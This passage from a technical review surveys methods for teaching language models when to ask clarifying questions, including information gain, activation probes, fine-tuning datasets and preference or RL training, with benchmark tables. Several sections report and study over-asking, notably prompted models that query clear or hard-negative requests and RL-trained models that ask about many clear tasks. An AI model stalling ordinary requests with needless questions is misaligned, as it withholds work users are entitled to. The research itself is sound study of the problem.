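Samples can also help a model choose what to ask. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, rank questions by expected information gain, which is the entropy over possible solutions now minus the average entropy after the user replies:

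EIG(q) = H(h | S) − Σ p(a | q, S) × H(h | S, q, a), summed over the possible replies a.

Here S is the request so far, h is the solution the user wants and q is the question.

Suppose the tax table covers 2018 and 2019 for both a parent company and a subsidiary, and all four readings of the carryforward question are equally likely. The entropy is 2 bits. Either reply to "2018 or 2019?" leaves two equally likely readings, or 1 bit of entropy, so asking the question gains 1 bit of information.

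Asking "Do you mean the subsidiary's 2018 figure?" separates one of the four readings from the other three. A "yes" leaves no uncertainty, while a "no" leaves three readings, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, down from 2 bits, so the question provides 0.81 bits of information.

Yet both questions raise the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. After the even split, the model always has a one-in-two chance. After the uneven split, it is certain to be right a quarter of the time and otherwise has a one-in-three chance, which gives 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The even split is better only if the model can ask a second yes-or-no question, which will then always identify the right reading. After the uneven split, a second question raises the chance of a correct guess only to 75%.

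Whether a question is worth asking depends on its expected value as well as its information gain. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, as in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scoring, the value of a question that costs c is

V = 2 × (increase in the chance of being right) − c.

Either question above has a value of 2 × 0.25 − c = 0.5 − c, so asking one question is worthwhile if c is below 0.5. This rule can reject questions worth asking when the model could ask more than once. If c is 0.6, the first question isn't worth asking by itself. But two even splits make the answer certain, for a total reward of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, compared with an expected −0.5 from guessing.

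Information gain also doesn't measure how much a wrong guess matters. If one of two readings has a probability of 97%, a question that settles which is meant gains 0.19 bits and raises the chance of being right by 3 points. Under the scoring above, this raises the expected score by 0.06, which is less than a penalty of 0.1 for asking. If a wrong guess would delete an important file and lose 10 instead of 1, the same question raises the expected score by 11 × 0.03 = 0.33, so the model should ask.

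A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard mathematical model for making a series of decisions when something relevant, such as the user's intention, is hidden. It can account for later questions as well as the next one. Matsnev describes SAGE-Agent, which Suri and colleagues introduced in 2025, as a clarifier guided by a POMDP and trained with reinforcement learning, so it isn't an inference-only method.

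In practice, a model doesn't start with a list of readings, so Kobalczyk and colleagues have it generate a sample of possible solutions and several candidate questions, then work out what answer each solution implies for each question. The model asks the question whose answers split the solutions most evenly. Their formula subtracts a penalty for asking, but they kept the penalty constant in their experiments, so it didn't affect the choice of question.

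They first tested the method on a version of Twenty Questions about animals. With 20 candidate animals and five candidate questions, the model had to simulate 100 answers before asking each question. The method clearly beat letting GPT-3.5 Turbo choose a question directly, but the advantage was much smaller for the more capable GPT-4o mini. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities did considerably worse than treating them as equally likely, another sign that those probabilities can be a poor guide to what the user has in mind.

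They then applied the method to programming. The model wrote several candidate programs and asked what the program should return for a particular input. Running the candidates showed, almost without error, what each would return. After four questions, the method produced correct programs more often than unassisted questioning, although the gain was again smaller for stronger models. The method doesn't determine whether a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking.

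Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measured how much newer models learn from conversations with a simulated user. After each turn, the model ranked 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, and some models also gave confidence scores. Dai and colleagues converted the confidence scores to entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy fell by at most about 0.03 on average for the GPT-5.4 family, which usually committed to a task within three turns. It fell by up to 0.29 for Qwen3.5 models, which took six to eight turns.

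However, lower entropy means only that a model has become more certain. In the shopping task, Qwen3.5-9B identified the right product 16% of the time despite its longer conversations, and GPT-5.4 did so 13%. With reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, the 14 models averaged between 22% and 32% across the three kinds of task, while people in the same setting reached 48%.

### Reading ambiguity from activations

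A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer for one word, the probe calculates

P(ambiguous) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. Using a probe adds very little computation, because the language model produces h anyway.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared probes with direct prompting in *Trick or Neat*. They altered 40 ambiguous examples to make a set of 1,529. For example, "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous because either person could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, but replacing it with "dress" removes it, because a dress can't help the man see. They asked four small models in eight ways whether each example was ambiguous. Average accuracy was 36–53% for ambiguous grammar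 and 27–49% for ambiguous words, and Gemma classified almost every example as ambiguous.

Linear probes did much better. On Llama 3 and Gemma, probes on activations at the last noun or the final punctuation mark exceeded 90% accuracy. Probes at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, reached 85–90%.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. The prompting tests covered the whole dataset, but the probe tests used 142 variants of the telescope sentence. The probes were also trained on labelled variants of that sentence, while the prompts included no examples. And the last noun often determines the label, so a probe could do well by recognising words for things people see through. It couldn't do this from the first-layer activations, so it must use something the model computes later. But that might be a distinction between optical instruments and other objects, which wouldn't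 help detect a missing year in a tax question.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested this by changing the activations. They took N pairs of ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites, and calculated the average difference in activations:

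v = (1/N) × Σ (h_ambiguous − h_clear).

They then added this "ambiguity direction" to the activations while the model was running:

h_new = h + α × ρ × v / |v|,

where ρ is the typical size of the activations and α sets the strength of the change.

Moving the activations along this direction changed the models' judgements of ambiguity, more so for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. This is some evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but Nikas and colleagues describe the effect as weak. Adding the direction can also cause false alarms, as when a model called a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born slightly ambiguous.

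They also measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy on AmbigQA. Adding the direction reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.54 to 0.46. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13, and fine-tuning guided by ambiguity directions to 0.09. Guiding the fine-tuning with random directions gave 0.14, so the ambiguity directions helped, but most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning itself.

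Like *Knowing but Not Showing*, these studies support the idea that a model can hold information relevant to ambiguity without acting on it. But neither study shows that models have a general representation of ambiguity or tests whether the information could help a model decide when to ask. Nikas and colleagues also didn't separate ambiguity from uncertainty or difficulty. A more direct test would be to train a probe on some kinds of ambiguity, use it to decide when the model asks about other kinds, and measure the resulting selectivity.

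## Supervised fine-tuning on clarification examples

If a model has information about ambiguity that it doesn't use, one remedy is supervised fine-tuning on clarification examples. For a request x whose desired response consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

The loss is small when the model gives every token of the desired response a high probability. Nothing in the formula measures ambiguity. Suppose a model can't tell a group of training requests apart, and a fraction f of them come with a clarifying question. If the model asks with probability p, its average loss on the choice between asking and answering is

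−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = f. The model therefore learns to ask as often as the examples do among requests that look alike to it, and whoever labels the examples decides when the trained model will ask.

### Training on questions the model finds ambiguous

Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), a method Kim and colleagues published in 2024, uses the model to select some of its own training examples. The method assumes that ambiguity depends partly on a model's knowledge, as in the *Jungle Book* example above.

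In the first of APA's four stages, the model answers every question in the AmbigQA training set, and the researchers keep the questions it answers correctly. A response to an ambiguous question counts as correct only if it asks for clarification. The untrained models never asked for clarification on the test sets, so the questions kept at this stage are presumably almost all clear ones.

In the second stage, the model rewrites each question it got wrong, adding whatever details it thinks are missing. Kim and colleagues then compare how predictable the two versions are. For a question x with N tokens, the average entropy is

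H(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v),

where pᵢ(v) is the probability the model gives to v as the i-th token. If x′ is the rewritten question, the perceived ambiguity is

gain = H(x) − H(x′).

Kim and colleagues count a question as ambiguous if its information gain is above 0.1, whatever its label in AmbigQA. This measure differs from the information gain that Kobalczyk and colleagues use to choose questions.

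In the third stage, the model either receives a stock response, such as "Your question is ambiguous. Can you clarify your question?", or writes a specific clarifying question by comparing x with x′. The last stage fine-tunes the model on equal numbers of clear questions, paired with answers, and questions perceived as ambiguous, paired with clarification requests.

The self-chosen labels are sometimes better than the official ones. AmbigQA labels "How many pages in a brave new world?" as clear. The model's rewrite specified the 1932 edition by Aldous Huxley, and its clarifying question was "Which edition of the book are you interested in?", which is sensible because page counts differ between editions. But the method can also fail when the model gets a fact wrong. In rewriting a question about who sings "Don't Mess Around with Jim", a song from 1972, the model added "in the 1960s". The false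 detail produced too little gain, so the question counted as clear, although AmbigQA labels it ambiguous. Another possible weakness of the measure is that a rewrite can lower the average entropy just by adding predictable words, such as "by Aldous Huxley" after the book's title.

### What about 3,000 examples achieved

Kim and colleagues compared four inference-only methods with four trained ones on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They used two F1 scores. The detection score is the usual F1 for asking about ambiguous questions. For the answering score,

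precision = clear questions answered correctly / all questions answered

recall = clear questions answered correctly / all clear questions.

A model loses precision by answering ambiguous questions and loses recall by asking about clear ones.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on two of the five test sets. In the trivia set, GPT-4o made half of the 1,000 questions ambiguous by removing details. In the geographic set, 129 of 635 questions have answers that depend on a place the user didn't name. The first row gives calculated results for a model that always asks for clarification.

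| Method | Training examples | Trivia: answering | Trivia: detection | Geographic: answering | Geographic: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.8 |
| Plain prompt | 0 | 47.7 | 0 | 30.4 | 0 |
| Ambiguity-aware prompt | 0 | 27.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 32.4 |
| Agreement among samples | 0 | 53.1 | 72.6 | 6.8 | 34.4 |
| Answer, then judge ambiguity | 0 | 48.0 | 5.0 | 29.7 | 8.2 |
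| Fine-tuned, random examples | 3,088 | 54.7 | 71.0 | 31.9 | 37.2 |
| Fine-tuned, highest-entropy examples | 3,088 | 58.8 | 75.0 | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| Fine-tuned, all examples | 10,036 | 58.1 | 71.3 | 37.7 | 41.5 |
| APA, stock responses | 3,088 | 63.0 | 75.5 | 40.0 | 41.9 |

The ambiguity-aware prompt tells the model that it may reply "The question is ambiguous". Its detection score is only slightly higher than that of always asking on trivia, and slightly lower on the geographic questions. The scores also imply that the model correctly answered about 72% of the clear trivia questions with the plain prompt, at most 34% with the ambiguity-aware prompt, and at least 50% after APA training. Llama 2 13B had the same problem with the ambiguity-aware prompt, so nearly doubling the model's size didn't help. *Correct-Detect* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between detecting ambiguous pronouns and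 correctly interpreting clear ones.

Sampling was more competitive on trivia, where it roughly matched fine-tuning on random examples, but it did very poorly on the geographic questions. Kim and colleagues chose the sampling threshold that best balanced the two scores.

The choice of training examples mattered more than their number. APA with stock responses beat training on all 10,036 examples in 29 of 30 comparisons (two scores on five test sets for three models), though some margins were tiny. For Mistral, APA used only 1,382 examples. Random subsets of the same size usually did worse than the full set, so the smaller size alone doesn't explain APA's advantage.

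The evidence that the model's own labels are better than AmbigQA's is weaker. In another test, Kim and colleagues chose the highest-gain examples only from those AmbigQA labels ambiguous. The resulting model scored 74.0 for detection on trivia, compared with 75.7 for APA with generated questions. That gap of 1.7 points is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, which was 1 to 1.5 points.

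Three features of the evaluation favour the trained models or make the scores harder to interpret. First, a response counted as a clarification request only if it contained one of 13 expressions, such as "ambiguous", "not sure" or "clarify". The stock responses always contain one, but a prompted model that replied "Which president do you mean?" would have received no credit. Second, the stock responses scored slightly better overall than specific questions, even though they don't tell users what was unclear. Third, some of the "clear" trivia questions are ambiguous. They come from TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). If the 500 clear test questions are typical, a clarifying question would have been appropriate for around 80 of them but would have counted as an error.

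*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) retested APA on relabelled questions. Its scores measure only how well a method classifies questions as ambiguous or clear. With the ambiguity-aware prompt, Llama 2 7B still classified practically every question as ambiguous, and APA did better. With the newer Qwen2.5 14B, the average of the two F1 scores was 57.3 for the prompt and 57.5 for APA. On a rebuilt version of the trivia test, the prompt scored higher, 63.9 to 60.6. Lee and colleagues describe their version of APA as relying on variation among answers, which isn't how Kim and colleagues measured ambiguity, so it may have been weaker than the original. Even so, APA's large advantage in 2024 may have depended on the prompted models following instructions poorly.

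### ClariEdge and its hard negatives

A more recent comparison, *A Small Model Asks Better* (IBM, October 2026), includes much stronger prompted models. It introduced ClariEdge, a dataset of 3,892 conversations that each end with a question to classify as ambiguous or clear. The dataset is designed for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. About half of the examples contain only the conversation. The rest also include documents from the search, which can reveal an ambiguity that the user couldn't see. For example, someone might ask whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken, unaware that Welsh, Breton and Cornish all fit the description.

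| Type of example | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 967 | 104 |
| Ordinary clear | 1,800 | 200 |
| Hard negative | 742 | 79 |

The researchers took the clear questions from existing conversations. To create some of the ambiguous questions, annotators picked a category of things mentioned in the documents, such as parks, and wrote a question that could apply to any of them, such as "What are the park's opening hours?" The researchers then attached each question to the end of an existing conversation, usually one on a similar topic.

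For the others, they asked Mistral Large 3 to write ambiguous final questions for existing conversations. The model often failed. After a conversation about bots, it wrote "What are their capabilities?", where "their" can only mean the bots. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand, kept the ambiguous ones and turned the failures into hard negatives. These include "Which one has the best battery life?", which asks for a comparison of all the products under discussion, and "When are the services of this division available?", after the user has said which division they work in.

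A model wrote the hard negatives as ambiguous questions, so other models might also mistake them for ambiguous ones. If phrases like "this division" appear only in ambiguous examples, f in the loss formula is 1 for those phrases, and the model being trained can minimise its loss by asking whenever one appears. Adding hard negatives that contain these phrases lowers f. If every ambiguous example and every hard negative contained such a phrase, f would be 967 / (967 + 742), or 57%, and the model could reduce its loss further only by checking whether the conversation settles what the phrase means.

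The researchers trained rank-32 LoRAs on two of IBM's small Granite models and on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Training ran on a single H100 GPU for up to 15 passes through the data and ended early if results on held-out examples stopped improving. The trained model outputs either "CLEAR" or a clarifying question. If the request has two or three possible meanings, the question includes a short answer for each. If it has four to eight, the question lists the meanings without answers, and if it has more, the question only asks which one the user means. IBM Granite's *rag-intrinsics-lib*, a public collection of LoRAs, includes one for query clarification on Granite 4.0 micro.

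### Which models over-ask

The fine-tuned Granite 4.1 3B classified 96.6% of the test questions correctly. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 64.8% when prompted, and the best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 79.4%. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification, with selectivity calculated over all the clear questions. It leaves out prompted Granite 4.0 micro, which did about as badly as prompted Granite 4.1 3B.

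| Model | Asks on ambiguous | Asks on ordinary clear | Asks on hard negatives | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 96.6% | 90 points |
| Granite 4.0 micro, fine-tuned | 84.6% | 1.5% | 12.7% | 92.4% | 80 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 1.5% | 13.9% | 90.1% | 72 points |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 79.4% | 39 points |
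| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 80.8% | 17.0% | 34.2% | 78.9% | 59 points |
| Granite 4.1 30B, prompted | 78.8% | 20.0% | 36.7% | 76.2% | 54 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 90.4% | 27.5% | 41.8% | 74.4% | 59 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 27.5% | 51.9% | 73.1% | 59 points |
| Granite 4.1 3B, prompted | 26.9% | 12.0% | 44.3% | 64.8% | 6 points |
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72.8% | 0 points |

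GPT-5.6 Sol asks for clarification too often. It caught slightly more of the ambiguous questions than the best fine-tuned model, but it also asked for clarification on half of the hard negatives and more than a quarter of the ordinary clear questions, which would mean hundreds of needless questions per thousand requests. GPT-4o asks too rarely and missed just over half of the ambiguous questions. Prompted Granite 4.1 3B makes both kinds of error, and it asked for clarification more often on hard negatives than on ambiguous questions.

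Accuracy is a misleading way to rank these models because nearly three-quarters of the test questions are clear. A model that never asked for clarification would score 72.8%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and well above prompted Granite 4.1 3B. GPT-4o has the highest accuracy of the prompted models mainly because it seldom asks. Its selectivity is 20 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B have the same selectivity despite asking at different rates. The differences in rate could come largely from different thresholds for asking, which a better prompt might change. The fine-tuned models' higher selectivity is harder to explain by a change in threshold. But the gain from training ranged from 84 points for Granite 4.1 3B to 13 for GPT-OSS-20B, which was already fairly good at the task.

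The fine-tuned Granite models also wrote more complete clarifying questions. For the ambiguous questions it recognized as ambiguous, Granite 4.1 3B covered 86% of the options in the reference clarifications, compared with 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the options either model offered were correct. However, Mistral Large 3 drafted the references for both training and testing, so the fine-tuned models could learn from 967 examples how many options a reference usually lists.

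### What happens without hard negatives

To test the value of hard negatives, the researchers retrained Granite 4.0 micro without them. Its accuracy on hard negatives fell from 87.3% to 35.4%, lower than that of any prompted model. It asked about 97.1% of ambiguous questions, up from 84.6%, and handled ordinary clear questions about as well as before. Removing the hard negatives also shrank the training set by a fifth and made ambiguous examples a larger share of it, which could have made the model ask more often in general. But that should have affected the ordinary clear questions too, so the missing hard negatives are the more likely cause of the drop.

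Hard negatives matter more in training when users often ask questions like them. Over all the clear test questions, leaving hard negatives out of training reduced selectivity only from 80 points to 77. The drop was small because the model also caught more of the ambiguous questions. If hard negatives were the only clear questions, selectivity would fall from 72 points to 33. Long conversations are full of words like "it" and "that one", so a chat assistant probably needs hard negatives more than a search engine that receives each query by itself.

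### One prompt against 3,509 examples

The seven prompted models were all instructed to output "CLEAR" if the last question had a clear interpretation, and otherwise to write a clarifying question in the format for the number of options. The instructions didn't include worked examples or mention the distinctions that the hard negatives teach, such as that "which one" can be a request for a comparison or that a follow-up can apply to everything under discussion. A person with only those instructions might make some of the same mistakes.

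The experiment therefore compares 3,509 labelled examples with none, as well as training with prompting. A developer with that many examples could use some of them to improve the prompt. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) describes one way to do this for text classification. In each of four rounds, a language model is given the four best prompts so far and eight examples they got badly wrong, then proposes 20 new prompts. A prompt can also include eight labelled examples similar to the input. With 500 labelled examples for each task, the procedure improved on the original prompt in all 13 configurations tested. The study didn't test clarification, so it doesn't show how much of ClariEdge's 17-point gap in accuracy a better prompt would close. But GPT-5.6 Sol's errors are heavily concentrated in over-asking, so adding a few rules about when not to ask would be an obvious thing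 to try.

### Learning to clarify or learning the labels

Fine-tuning could raise these scores by making the model better at judging whether the user's meaning is clear, or by teaching it what the dataset's makers count as ambiguous. Either change would improve results on a test labeled by the same people.

Ambiguity labels vary a lot. AmbigQA found that over half of natural search queries were ambiguous, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. *A²Search* (2025) roughly estimates 12.7% for Natural Questions, the set of Google searches AmbigQA was built from, counting only questions for which models found alternative answers with enough supporting evidence. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), researchers checked 1,928 supposedly ambiguous questions about images and judged only 51.6% ambiguous, 32.8% clear, and the rest uncertain or of poor quality.

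Lee and colleagues define ambiguity more strictly than AmbigQA does. They call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. AmbigQA labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" ambiguous because the answer could be a peak, a state or a country. Lee and colleagues label it clear because one reply could give all three. Of 1,679 AmbigQA questions, they changed 206 from ambiguous to clear, about a third of those originally labeled ambiguous, and 15 from clear to ambiguous.

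ClariEdge conflicts with AmbigQA in the same way. AmbigQA labels "Who took control of the Italian government in 1922?" as ambiguous because both Mussolini and the Fascists are valid answers. The IBM researchers say that a modern assistant would simply mention both. A model that perfectly learned AmbigQA's labels would ask for clarification here, so it would seem to ask too often when tested on ClariEdge. A model that perfectly learned ClariEdge's labels would answer the question and seem to ask too rarely on AmbigQA.

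Some of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on ClariEdge also seems to come from learning patterns that reflect how it was made. In the part of the test where models received documents, fine-tuned Granite 4.1 3B was right on all 196 questions. Annotators wrote the ambiguous questions in this part from a list of categories, the clear ones came from ordinary conversations, and there were no hard negatives. A model could do very well by recognising the annotators' style, or by noticing that a question didn't quite fit the conversation it was attached to.

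The conversation-only part is a better test because Mistral Large 3 wrote both the ambiguous questions and the hard negatives, leaving fewer clues of that kind. On those questions, fine-tuned Granite 4.1 3B had a selectivity of 81 points, and the best prompted model, GPT-4o, had 53. The lead is still large, but here it depends on the researchers' judgement of which questions were truly ambiguous. Two of them independently labelled 80 test examples and disagreed on four, all among the 20 hard negatives. In each disagreement, one of them must have departed from the dataset's label, so their 40 judgements of hard negatives matched the labels at most 90% of the time. The fine-tuned model matched them 96.2% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the model has probably learned some of the dataset's quirks, since it agreed with the labels more often than the researchers did.

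To address this concern, the IBM researchers tested Granite 4.0 micro, not the model that scored 96.6%, in two new subject areas, banking and telecommunications. It classified 92.6% of the Banking questions and 90.2% of the Telco questions correctly, compared with 92.4% on the original test. The best prompted models reached 70.4% and 71.9%. This is good evidence that the model hadn't merely memorised facts or vocabulary from its training subjects.

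However, the test covers new subjects using the same definition. The clear conversations came from *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark built from human-written conversations, and the researchers made the ambiguous questions and hard negatives the same way as before. GPT-4o's accuracy on hard negatives fell from 92.4% on the original test to 61.1% on Banking and 68.0% on Telco, while the fine-tuned model's rose from 87.3% to 93.1% and 89.3%. Overfitting to ClariEdge can't explain GPT-4o's drop, because it wasn't trained on ClariEdge, so the new hard negatives must have been harder for a model working only from the instructions. The fine-tuned model may have done better because it was better at following a conversation, or because it was trained on hundreds of examples made in the same way.

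Lee and colleagues provide limited evidence on what happens when the source of the labels changes too. They trained a small classifier on their own definition to detect contradictions among a frozen model's candidate answers. On their own test questions with Qwen2.5 14B, its F1 for clear questions was 13 points above the best competitor's. That lead shrank to less than a point on the rebuilt trivia test, which uses GPT-4o's alterations and a looser definition, so most of what the classifier had learned about when not to ask didn't carry over. Its lead for ambiguous questions fell only from 10 points to 8.

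The gain for Granite 4.1 3B is too large to come only from learning ClariEdge's labelling rules. Before training, it asked about hard negatives more often than about ambiguous questions, which is wrong under any sensible definition of ambiguity. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which already caught 93% of the ambiguous questions, much of the gap could come from a different standard for which clarifying questions are worth asking. To separate the effect of the labelling rules from differences in ability to detect ambiguity, researchers could put the rules and some of ClariEdge's examples into the prompts, then test the prompted and fine-tuned models on conversations collected and labelled by another team.

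## Preference learning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy clarifying questions, whether or not asking them improves the result. Preference learning and reinforcement learning can take results into account, because they compare possible responses and make the better ones more likely. Most chat models have already had this kind of training and still tend to guess what an ambiguous request means, so the effect depends on how the training determines which response is better.

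### Why models answer at once

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare possible replies to the same conversation, and developers train the model to produce the kind of reply people preferred. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that models rarely ask such questions because raters judge only the next reply. Raters don't see what a question would have led to, so it looks unfinished next to a complete answer.

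Suppose one reply to the carryforward question gives the 2018 figure and another asks which year the user means. A rater with no particular year in mind can check that the 2018 figure is in the table, and will probably prefer the reply that gives it. A user who meant 2019 would have been better off with the question, but that user doesn't rate the replies.

Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, though some indirect evidence supports it. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which RLHF was negatively correlated with a model's attempts to ask follow-up questions. That correlation doesn't show that the raters' limited view is the cause.

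### Judging a question by what it leads to

Zhang and colleagues propose delaying the judgement. The rater replies to the clarifying question, sees the model's next answer, and only then says which response was better. In their experiments, simulated users stood in for human raters. They took Google searches with several recorded answers and created one simulated user for each answer. If k users want answers y₁ to y_k, and user i ends up with the answer ŷᵢ, then

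score = (number of users for whom ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / k.

A direct answer is the same for every user, so if one user wants the 2018 figure and another wants the 2019 figure, it scores at most 0.5 on average. Asking "Which year?" scores 1 if the model then reads the table correctly. If the request is clear, both responses can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

The researchers trained their models on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a request x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻,

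loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

π is the probability the model now gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The table shows how well the answers that users received matched the answers they wanted, as an F1 score out of 100.

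| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, SFT | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, preferences after the next answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, SFT | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, preferences after the next answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models trained on preferences that judged each clarifying question by the answer that followed it scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on single-turn preferences. But this comparison doesn't test the explanation for why models answer at once, because the models that always ask learned from pairs in which both responses were clarifying questions. The single-turn labels came from an existing reward model, a program trained to predict preferences. The result shows that this reward model was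 poor at picking the more useful question, but not that it would have rated an answer above a clarifying question.

Asking for clarification also helped on searches labelled unambiguous, where Llama 2 scored 38.3, up from 25.4 when it answered directly. Part of this gain may come from hints given by the simulated users, who knew the answer they wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it.

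The models that could choose whether to ask were much less impressive. Llama 2 asked a question in about 56% of searches, and its decisions matched the ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, which implies a selectivity of only about 5 points. Always asking would have matched the labels about 60% of the time. Part of the reason is that the preferences reward a question only when the model can use the reply, regardless of the label. A separately trained classifier matched the labels more often (59.0%), but using it to decide when to ask slightly lowered the answer score, from 24.3 to 23.9. When the decision came from a ProCoT prompt, the score fell to 15.6.

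### Learning from whole conversations

STaR-GATE rewards questions about a user's preferences. GPT-4 first writes an ideal response from a description of the user's personality and interests. Mistral 7B, without that description, then holds ten short conversations with a simulated version of the user. The training program keeps the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable, and fine-tunes Mistral on its own questions and final response. After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's responses over the original's on 72% of tasks.

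Some of this improvement came from using the replies better. When the original model wrote the final responses from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons. Training on the questions alone made the model lose the ability to answer, so it kept asking questions. The method also doesn't teach a model when to ask, since every training conversation includes questions.

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which teaches a model to decide whether to ask a clarifying question or answer. ACT starts with conversations in which annotators have marked whether the assistant should ask or answer. The human response is the preferred one, and Gemini writes a rejected response that does the opposite. During training, the model also writes its own response. If it makes the wrong choice between asking and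 answering, its response becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, a simulated user continues the conversation to the end, and the model's whole side of the exchange becomes preferred or rejected depending on the final answer.

The table gives results on PACIFIC. The score for deciding is the average of the F1 scores for asking and for answering.

| Method | Example conversations | Deciding whether to ask | Answers after asking |
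|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, examples in the prompt | 10 | 81.4 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, examples and proactive prompt | 10 | 85.7 | 29.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT | 50 | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, ACT | 50 | 82.2 | 57.2 |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT | 250 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, ACT | 250 | 89.6 | 62.0 |

ACT helped most when there was little data. With 250 conversations, ordinary fine-tuning was nearly as good as ACT at deciding when to ask. Gemini, a larger model prompted with ten examples, was also competitive at deciding but made poorer use of the replies. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulated continuation from the 50-conversation version, the score for deciding barely changed, at 81.4, while the score for answers after asking fell to 50.1. Simulating the rest of the conversation therefore mainly taught the model to use the replies to its questions.

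A more explicit approach is to list the missing details and reward the model for asking about them. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, had a language model remove details from exam and mathematics questions and list what it removed. A judge model then scores each turn. Answering while the model should still be gathering information loses 2 points, and a question about nothing on the list loses 0.8. A question earns 0.8 if it covers some of the missing details and 1 if it covers all. On the last turn, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and another question loses 2.

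With this training, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, compared with 49.1% for a prompt that has the model ask before answering. Part of the gain may be unrelated to clarification, because the trained model's accuracy on complete medical exam questions also rose, from 65% to 94%, and such questions make up a quarter of the test.

The training also led to over-asking. On a separate set of tasks, the model asked about 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but it also asked about 38% of the clear ones, up from none. Its selectivity, the gap between those two rates, fell from 65 points to 57. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop makes sense, though, because every question used in training had something missing. Zhao and colleagues treat the change as a bias toward caution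 that developers can adjust.

### How CIGAsk rewards a question

Li and colleagues used a method called CIGAsk to produce the trained model in the tax-table example at the start of this report. CIGAsk gives separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a good question. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 1,300 clarification dialogues, then trained it with RL.

For each training question, the model produces five separate dialogues. At each step it can think, ask a question (up to three in total) or answer, which ends the dialogue. GPT-4o plays the user and is instructed to reply in under 20 words, give only the detail requested, never include figures, and push back if the question is vague.

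The reward for a dialogue has three parts:

reward = answer score + 0.3 × (information gain of each question) + timing bonus.

The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. To calculate information gain, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer y* with and without the user's reply u:

IG = log P(y* | dialogue with u) − log P(y* | dialogue without u).

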